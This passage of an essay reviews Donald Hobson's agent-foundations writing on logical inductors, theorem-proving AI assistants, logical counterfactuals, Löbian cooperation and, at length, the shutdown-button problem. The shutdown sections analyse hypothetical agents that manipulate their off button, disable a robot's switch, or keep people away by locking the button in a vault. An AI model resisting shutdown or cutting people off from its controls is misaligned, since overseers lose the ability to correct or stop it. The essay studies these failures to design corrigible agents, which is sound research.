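Steven Byrnes asked why some traders couldn't specialize in the ordinary natural numbers, since Rischel had said that all the variables stood for these. But PA's axioms are also true of structures with extra, "nonstandard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, a nonstandard number encodes a "proof" of 0 = 1. Hobson replied that no formula is true of all the ordinary numbers and false of the nonstandard ones, so a trader cannot express the restriction.

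Byrnes also tried to construct a concrete paradox, a sentence $P$ stating that the inductor's probability for $P$ ends up below 0.5. He took this to mean that the probability is below 0.5 at every step. Hobson pointed out that a limit depends only on the steps after some point, so an exception at the start would not matter. Hobson knew the paper's result for a related sequence of sentences, in which the $n$th sentence states that its own probability on day $n$ is below 0.5, and those probabilities tend to 0.5. He had not yet worked out what happens with a single sentence about the limit.

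The non-dogmatism theorem settles that case, assuming that PA proves only truths. If PA proved $P$, the price would go to 1 and $P$ would be false. If PA refuted $P$, the price would go to 0 and $P$ would be true. PA therefore does neither, so the limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.5, $P$ is true, and otherwise $P$ is false. The limiting price is never on the correct side of 0.5. This is consistent, because the inductor's prices only have to converge to the truth on sentences that PA can decide.

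### Traders with unlimited money

Hobson opened *What happens with logical induction when...*, posted in March 2023, by asking whether the market needs its theorem prover. He suggested replacing it with a few simple programs that never run out of money. One of them would push the price of $X$ toward one minus the price of $\neg X$, risking up to $n$ dollars on day $n$. Hobson thought that such programs could replace any axioms, and that the result would be a logical inductor.

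In what he called a guess, the alignment researcher Mark Xu said that Hobson was basically right but that continuity was a problem. A program with infinite money would jump from unlimited buying to unlimited selling as the price crossed its target. The market would instead need a family of programs, with larger and larger sums at stake as the jump became steeper.

Another reader objected that unlimited money would break the fixed-point theorem, which needs a compact set (here, closed and bounded). This looks mistaken, because the set that has to be compact is the set of possible prices, which stay between 0 and 1 however rich the traders are. Infinite orders would still be a problem, as Xu noted, but Hobson's program risks only $n$ dollars on day $n$, so its orders can be finite and continuous.

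The budgets are a more serious difficulty. In Hobson's favor, a program that buys shares in the axioms never loses money if the axioms are true, so the other traders can't get rich at its expense. But the original algorithm uses the prover to work out which losses are still possible. Without a prover, it would have to cut off a trader that kept buying "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, as though the sentence might still prove false. Hobson's rich programs would then have to correct all such prices themselves, and nobody in the exchange showed that they could. Dropping the prover would also save less than it might appear to, because the paper's "prover" doesn't have to search for proofs. A program that lists the axioms, including those of first-order logic, is enough.

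Hobson then asked what would happen if the axioms were inconsistent. Suppose that one trader backs $X$, another backs $\neg X$, and a third forces the two prices to add up to 1. If all three have unlimited money, the backers keep buying until both shares cost \$1, and at those prices the third trader sells both without limit. Xu also answered this question, saying that trading would not stop at any price, so the market would fail. If the infinite orders were instead allowed to cancel, he said, the prices could be anything.

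Finite orders show why. Let $x$ and $y$ be the prices of $X$ and $\neg X$. Suppose that the backers order $a(1-x)$ shares of $X$ and $b(1-y)$ shares of $\neg X$, and that the third trader orders $c(1-x-y)$ of each, where a negative order is a sale. Purchases and sales balance when

$$a(1-x) = c(x+y-1) = b(1-y).$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equal, both prices are 2/3. Anyone else can then sell one share of each for \$1.33 and owe only \$1, whichever turns out true, and can repeat this the next day. If $c$ is much larger than $a$ and $b$, the prices add up to almost exactly 1, but $x$ is close to $a/(a+b)$. The "probability" of $X$ then measures only how much money its backer has compared with the other side. If all three fortunes grow without limit, the result can be any price between 0 and 1, depending on how fast each grows.

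Hobson's last question returned to logical counterfactuals. He imagined adding a trader with infinite money, certain that Fermat's last theorem is false, to a consistent market for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. He asked whether the market would still give high probability to basic arithmetic, and whether its prices would make sense as a counterfactual. Since the theorem has a proof, this is another case of inconsistent axioms, and it fails in the same way if the money is truly unlimited.

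Now suppose the traders have finite money. Take a proof in the style of Hobson's graph, a chain of $L$ steps from an axiom to Fermat's last theorem in which each sentence is equivalent to the next. One trader holds the axiom's price at 1, another holds the theorem's at 0, and equally rich traders pull each pair of neighboring prices together. Each price in between settles halfway between its neighbors, so a sentence $k$ steps from the axiom has price $1 - k/L$. Simple facts near the axioms stay close to 1 and sentences near Fermat's theorem fall close to 0, which is roughly what Hobson hoped for. But these prices are just distances along a proof, and they depend on the choice of rules as much as the distances in his 2019 sequence did. The market is also exploitable, since a trader can buy a sentence in the chain and sell its more expensive neighbor for a riskless profit of $1/L$ dollars.

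### Machines that prove theorems about machines

In the same month, Hobson proposed a more practical use for formal logic. *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* (2023) describes a machine-learning model that only writes formal proofs. People would give it definitions, building up from ZFC to ideas such as limits and gradients, but no proofs. It would train by trying to prove or disprove random well-formed statements. Computer programs are mathematical objects, so with a few more definitions, researchers could use it to answer questions of the form "will program $X$ do $Y$?"

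Researchers would then pose a toy problem and ask for short programs that solve it and that the model can prove many short theorems about. Without filtering, this search would probably produce trivial theorems, so Hobson wanted to discard theorems that hold for trivial programs, theorems with proofs of only a few lines, and anything that a second model with a tenth of the parameters could prove. People would read the remaining theorems, hoping to find "genius insights into the nature of AI".

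Hobson thought asking the questions would be safe, because the model would have little information about human psychology, physics or the processor it ran on, and its training would give it almost no reason to work out who was asking or why. But he warned against giving large amounts of computing power to the programs it produced as answers, and advised against even having software installed that could run them.

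The plan depends on somebody choosing the right toy problem. A prover can only search for what someone has defined, and much of agent foundations is a search for definitions, such as one for a sensible logical counterfactual. A prover would help by quickly testing proposed definitions and finding the spurious proofs that spoil them, but it would not show that a definition captured what people meant.

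In September 2024 Hobson returned to the subject in *Using LLM's for AI Foundation research and the Simple Solution assumption*, with language models in place of the specialized prover. Proposals like these need a simple solution to exist. The number of possible programs doubles with every added bit, so a search that favors short programs and short theorems will find a good agent design only if that design is short. It is somewhat encouraging that a few pages of definitions are enough to specify a logical inductor. But those definitions describe an ideal reasoner, and making it usable has been the hard part.

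Hobson took the idea to its extreme in 2025, in a comment under Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025). He imagined an incredibly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. The condition "this text is a valid proof of $S$, at most $n$ symbols long" translates into such a list, and any solution to the list spells out a proof. With a proof checker, the algorithm could therefore prove any statement that has a proof of manageable length. With a fluid simulator, it could design aerofoils. (It would be no help with sentences that have no proof, such as PA's consistency within PA.)

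Hobson then suggested that an empty Python terminal is in a sense already a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction from the people in charge of it. It does whatever they tell it to in Python. He felt that something was missing but found it hard to say what. One candidate is the ability to work from a goal that nobody has formalized. An engineer can write a program that scores an aerofoil, but agent foundations researchers have no comparable program for scoring a theory of counterfactuals.

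Machines have turned out not to need a fast algorithm for 3-SAT to prove hard theorems. Such an algorithm would mean that P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence published *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), which its AI research system had found and which a computer can check in full. The conjecture had been open for well over a decade, and Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that open problems throughout mathematics were now "dropping like flies". Later that month, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long considered a "warmup" for it.

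Hobson's hope that people would learn from a prover's output has had mixed results so far. The day after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. People have learned more from the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) reorganized it into four main steps and connected each to earlier work, with some help from Anthropic's public models. However, the system that found the proof ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, while Hobson's case for safety was about a prover that knew almost nothing except mathematics.

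## 2023 to 2025: shutdown buttons, near-copies and the prisoner's dilemma

In September 2023 Hobson turned to the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that stops when people press a button, without giving it a reason to interfere with the button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an agent two utility functions, $U_N$ for normal work and $U_S$ for shutting down. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It should shut down after a press, neither prevent nor cause one, build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise maximize $U_N$. Simply switching from $U_N$ to $U_S$ after a press does not achieve this. The agent gains by keeping people away from the button if shutting down scores too low, and by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming, if shutting down scores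 too high.

Soares and colleagues tried to make the agent indifferent by adding a correction to $U_S$. After a first action $a$, the correction is

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a],$$

so the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It then chooses $a$ as a $U_N$-maximizer would if it were sure that nobody would press. Such an agent won't accept even a tiny cost to make the machines it builds obey the button. It also has a reason to manage the news. Suppose that a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, so that watching it is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button means heads, and the agent values the plan at 10. Soares and colleagues had no design that met all their requirements, but they thought that counterfactual reasoning might cure this second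 fault.

### Balancing two goals

Hobson put forward his own design as a question, *What is wrong with this "utility switch button problem" approach?* Let $X$ be 1 if someone presses the button and 0 if nobody does, and let both utilities be positive. The agent cares about two numbers, $E[X\,U_S]$ and $E[(1-X)\,U_N]$. Hobson considered the policies on the Pareto frontier, where raising one number means lowering the other. An agent finds such a policy by maximizing

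$$\lambda\,E[X\,U_S] + (1-\lambda)\,E[(1-X)\,U_N]$$

for some weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only an unpressed button is worth anything to it, and at $\lambda = 1$ only a pressed one. Random mixtures of policies make the frontier continuous, so Hobson argued that somewhere in between there is a policy for which a small change in the chance of a press makes no difference. This requires

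$$\lambda\,E[U_S \mid X=1] = (1-\lambda)\,E[U_N \mid X=0].$$

An agent with that policy should never give anything up to make the button more or less likely to be pressed. Hobson expected the result to cover any subagents too, since a policy includes everything the agent sets in motion.

A reader tested the idea on a robot that fetches coffee. Its off switch works only at the halfway point, and a cat may be in the way just beyond that. The robot gains 1 point for coffee, loses 0.1 for disabling the switch and loses 0.2 for walking around the cat. If it does neither, someone switches it off and it scores 0. A robot whose only goal is coffee therefore scores 0.8 by avoiding the cat and 0.9 by disabling the switch. The reader couldn't see which pair of utility functions would change this.

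Hobson suggested coffee for one and, for the other, as few transistor flips as possible in a house with no other electronics. He then went through the robot's options and found two left on the frontier. The robot could hit the cat and let someone switch it off, or it could disable the switch and hit the cat. He thought his method would choose between them at random. The robot would then sometimes give something up to disable its own switch, which the design was supposed to prevent.

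He later added an edit above this reply, which appears in *All of Donald Hobson's Comments + Replies*, calling the whole approach "irreparably flawed". The approach he meant was his own. His reason was not the cat. Suppose that there is a 50% chance of a press, and that a separate coin toss pays the AI in either staples or paperclips. Say it is supposed to value staples after a press and paperclips otherwise. It could build a device that makes the payout follow the button, or one that makes the button follow the coin:

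| | Pressed, staples | Pressed, paperclips | Unpressed, staples | Unpressed, paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Button controls payout | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Coin controls button | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Either device gives the AI what it values every time instead of half the time. People wouldn't object to the first, but the second takes away their control of the button. An agent that looks only at actions, probabilities and utilities can't tell the two devices apart. Adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the chance of a press is 50% in every row. Hobson concluded that a design has to use "the arrow of time", the structure of cause and effect. This is close to the problem Soares and colleagues found with the coin and the arm, though the missing information is clearer in Hobson's version.

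### Conditioning and intervening

An agent can suppose that a button is unpressed by conditioning or by intervening. Conditioning treats the unpressed button as evidence about its causes, while intervening sets the button's state in the agent's model and leaves the causes unchanged. Once the agent has built the arm, conditioning on an unpressed button makes heads certain. Intervening leaves the probability of heads at 50%, so building the arm is worth 5, no more than watching.

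John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used intervention in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. His AI contains two subagents, each with a veto. If either objects to an action, the AI takes a default action instead. Writing $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ for an intervention, they maximize

$$E[u_1 \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{unpressed}),\, \text{observations}] \quad\text{and}\quad E[u_2 \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{pressed}),\, \text{observations}],$$

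where $u_1$ rewards normal work and $u_2$ rewards shutdown. Each subagent acts as though the button were certain to go its way. They therefore agree that whichever turns out to be right will take full control, which each sees as an excellent deal. The vetoes stop the AI from doing anything in the meantime that is worse than the default for either of them, such as building a successor that cares only about $u_1$. Wentworth also claimed, with less confidence, that the AI wouldn't manipulate the button, because neither subagent thinks that anything can affect it.

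Hobson disagreed. He imagined a lottery that would give the AI a great many paperclips and make it harder to shut down, which he reduced to three equally likely cases. In case A someone presses the button, in case B nobody does, and both utilities are 0 in each. In case C the AI gets control of the button, with $u_1 = 6$ and $u_2 = -6$. If it presses the button in case C, the button is unpressed only in B and pressed in A and C, so the first subagent expects 0 and the second expects $(0-6)/2 = -3$. If it leaves the button alone, the first expects $(0+6)/2 = 3$ and the second expects 0. Both do better if the AI keeps the button unpressed in case C, so neither vetoes the plan.

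Wentworth replied that Hobson was treating the intervention as an ordinary conditional. The numbers support him. If the payoffs don't depend on the button itself, an intervention leaves all three cases equally likely, and neither subagent has anything to gain:

| | Subagent 1 expects | Subagent 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, AI presses in case C | 0 | −3 |
| Conditioning, AI does not press in case C | 3 | 0 |
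| Intervening, AI does either | 2 | −2 |

Hobson accepted the correction and said he could see only two faults in the design as Wentworth had meant it. The first was that the subagents believe the button presses itself, so the AI has no coherent probability for a press, which one subagent puts at 1 and the other at 0. The second was that neither subagent has any reason to let people reach the button. They believe people can't press it but can cut its wires or block the camera watching it. Both subagents depend on reading the button correctly, so both would like it in a vault, surrounded by sensors, with no people nearby.

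The trouble with beliefs was already known. *stop buttons and causal graphs*, an earlier LessWrong post, describes an AI that treats the button as a coin toss that nothing can influence. The AI would repair a broken circuit breaker to learn the button's state, but it might step on a button left on the floor. An edit marks the design as obsolete because the AI would make bad side bets about the button. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* raises the same objection to a similar design and adds a more serious one. An AI that plans for worlds in which the button mysteriously fails must expect people to try something else, such as bombs, so it has a reason to stop them beforehand.

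Under Wentworth's post, a commenter made the point about bets again. Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent that trades on the AI's true beliefs, but he didn't know whether this would bring back a reason to influence the button. He had also said from the start that the design doesn't make the AI protect the button or the people who use it. Hobson's vault seems to me the more damaging objection, since

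 it gives the AI an active reason to keep people away, and a shutdown button that nobody can reach is useless.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) avoids the question of how to suppose that a shutdown button is pressed. It trains agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so they have no preference about when shutdown comes. Its experiments use simple agents that collect coins in a grid containing a button that delays shutdown.

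Wentworth expected his design to fail in the usual ways that causal reasoning does, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor may be simulating the agent. He suggested fixing this by intervening on every simulated instance of the button at once. That requires knowing what counts as an instance, and Hobson's next question was about the same difficulty.

### How much changes when one agent defects

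In December 2024 Hobson asked *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals?* He pictured a logical counterfactual as a function $f$ that assigns each proposition a number between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning that it would be true under the supposition. His example was again the falsity of Fermat's last theorem, the claim a rich trader defended in his earlier example. He wanted $f(\text{“}2+2=4\text{”})$ to be above 0.9, and trivial rewordings of Fermat's theorem to be mostly false. *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* sets much the same requirements in general terms, namely that a supposition should change only what depends on it and should not make everything provable.

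It is harder to say what else would be true. Hobson asked whether $f$ would pick out a particular counterexample, such as $14^3 + 26^3 = 29^3$. The left side is 20,320 and the right side is 24,389, so accepting it means giving up very simple arithmetic. The function might instead spread probability over many candidates. Each of them fails a similar calculation, so if $f$ agrees with arithmetic, it must give a probability close to 1 that a counterexample exists and close to 0 that any given candidate is one. Hobson's last option was a nonstandard number. This can't work in a model of ZFC, because ZFC proves the theorem for all the numbers in the model, so it would need a weaker theory that can't prove the theorem.

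An agent using logical decision theory (LDT) considers what would follow from the supposition "I defect". On the narrowest reading, its exact copies defect too, along with anyone whose move depends on a detailed simulation of it, and the rest of the world stays the same. On a broader reading, all LDT agents defect in prisoner's dilemmas. Hobson wondered whether, on a still broader reading, early humans would have defected against each other and died out. He complained that the work he had seen treated everything as either an exact simulation of the agent or completely unlike it.

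One reply was to use probabilities. Suppose that my twin cooperates with probability $p$ if I cooperate, and defects with probability $q$ if I defect. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects), cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting $5 - 4q$. Cooperation is better when

$$3p + 4q > 5.$$

If $p$ and $q$ are equal, they need only exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

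Hobson answered that the difficulty was finding $p$ and $q$. He imagined a machine that copies a person but deletes a random 0.001% of the neurons (under a million in a human brain). The original knows it is the original, and nothing it does causes the copy's choice, so any connection between their choices is logical. Hobson asked how anyone could calculate the probabilities "even in principle".

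An experiment could estimate only one of $p$ and $q$. Someone could make a thousand damaged copies, put them all in the same situation and measure what fraction act like the original. If the original cooperates, that fraction is an estimate of $p$, but there is no estimate of $q$ because the original never defects. The five-and-ten problem has the same gap, since an agent has no evidence about the bill it doesn't take.

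### Cooperation by proof

The LessWrong user JBlack objected that two LDT agents could not have perfect knowledge of each other's source code. If they did, JBlack argued, each could verify that the other reasons with a consistent system that includes arithmetic. By running the other on its own code, each could then also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. JBlack concluded that agents with source code can implement at best a limited and flawed version of LDT. Another reader asked whether an agent that reads source code would have to solve the halting problem, which means deciding for every program whether it ever stops.

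Hobson replied that the halting problem is a worst-case result, and that most agents are not so hard to predict. He also remembered a paper in which each agent searches through all proofs up to some enormous length, say $10^{100}$ symbols, for a proof of "if I cooperate, then they cooperate", and cooperates if it finds one.

These agents do cooperate, without needing to verify anyone's consistency. The proof is trivial for exact copies, since the same program gives the same output, but it uses Löb's theorem for two differently written programs of this kind. Ignoring the length limit for now, let $S$ be the statement "the first agent cooperates if and only if the second does".

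1. Suppose that $S$ is provable. Each agent then finds a proof that if it cooperates, the other does.
2. Both therefore cooperate, which makes $S$ true.
3. The formal system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves $\Box S \to S$.
4. By Löb's theorem it proves $S$, and both agents cooperate.

The same reasoning that makes an agent take the five-dollar bill gives a good result here. The agents are also hard to exploit. If the system proves only truths, an agent that cooperates has correctly proved that its opponent will too. Against an opponent that always defects, there is no proof of "if I cooperate, they cooperate", because such a proof would make the agent cooperate and the statement would then be false.

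Work on "program equilibrium", including a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and others, studies programs that choose their moves by reading each other's code. A standard example is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. *Saving Time* calls the way two FairBots reach cooperation a "Löbian handshake". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends this kind of result to agents with limited resources, as Hobson's reply requires. A limit of $n$ symbols takes only about $\log n$ symbols to write down, so for large $n$ a proof that mentions the limit can still fit within it.

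JBlack is right that there are no ideal agents that can verify their own consistency. But the argument doesn't rule out cooperation between real programs, which can act on a proof without first proving that their proof system is reliable. Hobson's example has a different weakness, which is that his agents follow a fixed rule about proofs and never work out what would happen if they defected. They don't use logical counterfactuals, so the example doesn't explain them. It also doesn't help with the damaged copy, because a proof search either succeeds or fails, and it could prove very little about a person with missing neurons.

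### Asking a logical inductor

In the same discussion, Hobson asked whether logical induction could handle logical counterfactuals. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives two reasons why the obvious approach fails. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor to estimate what it would get from taking a five-dollar bill or a ten, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. A rich trader can make the ten look worthless by placing bets conditional on the agent taking it. The agent then takes the five, which voids the bets, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

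If the agent sometimes takes a bill at random, the trader loses money on its wrong bets, but predictors are still a problem, as they were for the security guard. Suppose the agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if the inductor predicts that it will take the five. The inductor doesn't know when the agent will experiment, so its prediction is the same whichever bill the experiment picks. The ten therefore always looks better, so the agent settles on it and misses the larger reward. For the same reason, it learns to defect against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it.

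The other obstacle arises when an agent learns a bit $b$ that a powerful predictor does not know. When $b = 1$, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would take the five when $b = 0$. Before learning $b$, the agent would want to commit to taking the five when $b = 0$. Once it knows that $b = 0$, it gains nothing by taking the five, so it takes the ten. Poker players face this problem whenever they play a weak hand in a way that protects their strong ones. An ordinary Bayesian agent can go back to its prior and choose a policy for both values of $b$, but a logical inductor has no such prior.

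*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes running an inductor briefly and using it to choose a policy for using the results of a longer run. This handles several of the examples, though the post describes it as unlikely to provide the insight expected of a real solution. The agent also has to stop the first run at the right point, before it knows too much.

### Agents without a built-in order of time

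Hobson's most general comment on agents is a reply to *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)*. That post describes an ideal agent as a kind of double mirror that works back from observations to their causes, and from goals to the actions that would achieve them. Hobson objected that this makes time a basic part of the agent's design, when it should be "a contingency of physics".

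His alternative combines inputs and outputs into "aputs". A policy is a set of aputs, and physics determines which sets are possible. He defines an aput as an input or an output, but his conditions make sense only if a policy is a set of input–output pairs. On an ordinary computer, each input must have exactly one output. On a reversible computer, different inputs must also have different outputs, and every output must come from some input. If the computer can create a contradiction that stops the timeline, an input may have no output. An agent spread over several places can't use information that hasn't had time to arrive.

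A machine with two inputs, "pressed" and "unpressed", and two outputs, "work" and "stop", has four possible input-output pairs and therefore 16 sets of pairs. Four of these sets are valid policies on an ordinary computer, two on a reversible one, and nine on a computer that can stop the timeline. In each case, the agent's task is to pick one of the valid policies.

He had made a similar suggestion in 2022. Wentworth (2022) argued in *Against Time in Agent Models* that an agent made of many parts has no single clock, and that a causal graph without loops describes it better than a timeline. Hobson replied that this fails if there are closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that return to their own past, and proposed aputs as a more general formalism. Loops may matter even without such curves. *Saving Time* suggests that when two FairBots cooperate, each one's cooperation in some sense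 causes the other's, with no obvious order between them.

But the formalism doesn't help with the shutdown button. Hobson's failed design also started from the set of all possible policies. He abandoned it because two policies could have the same probabilities and utilities even though the button controlled the coin in one and the coin controlled the button in the other. An agent that picks from a set of aputs would have the same trouble unless its model of the world included what causes what and its goals took this into account. So Hobson can consistently leave time out of the definition of an agent, but not out of everything the agent uses to choose.
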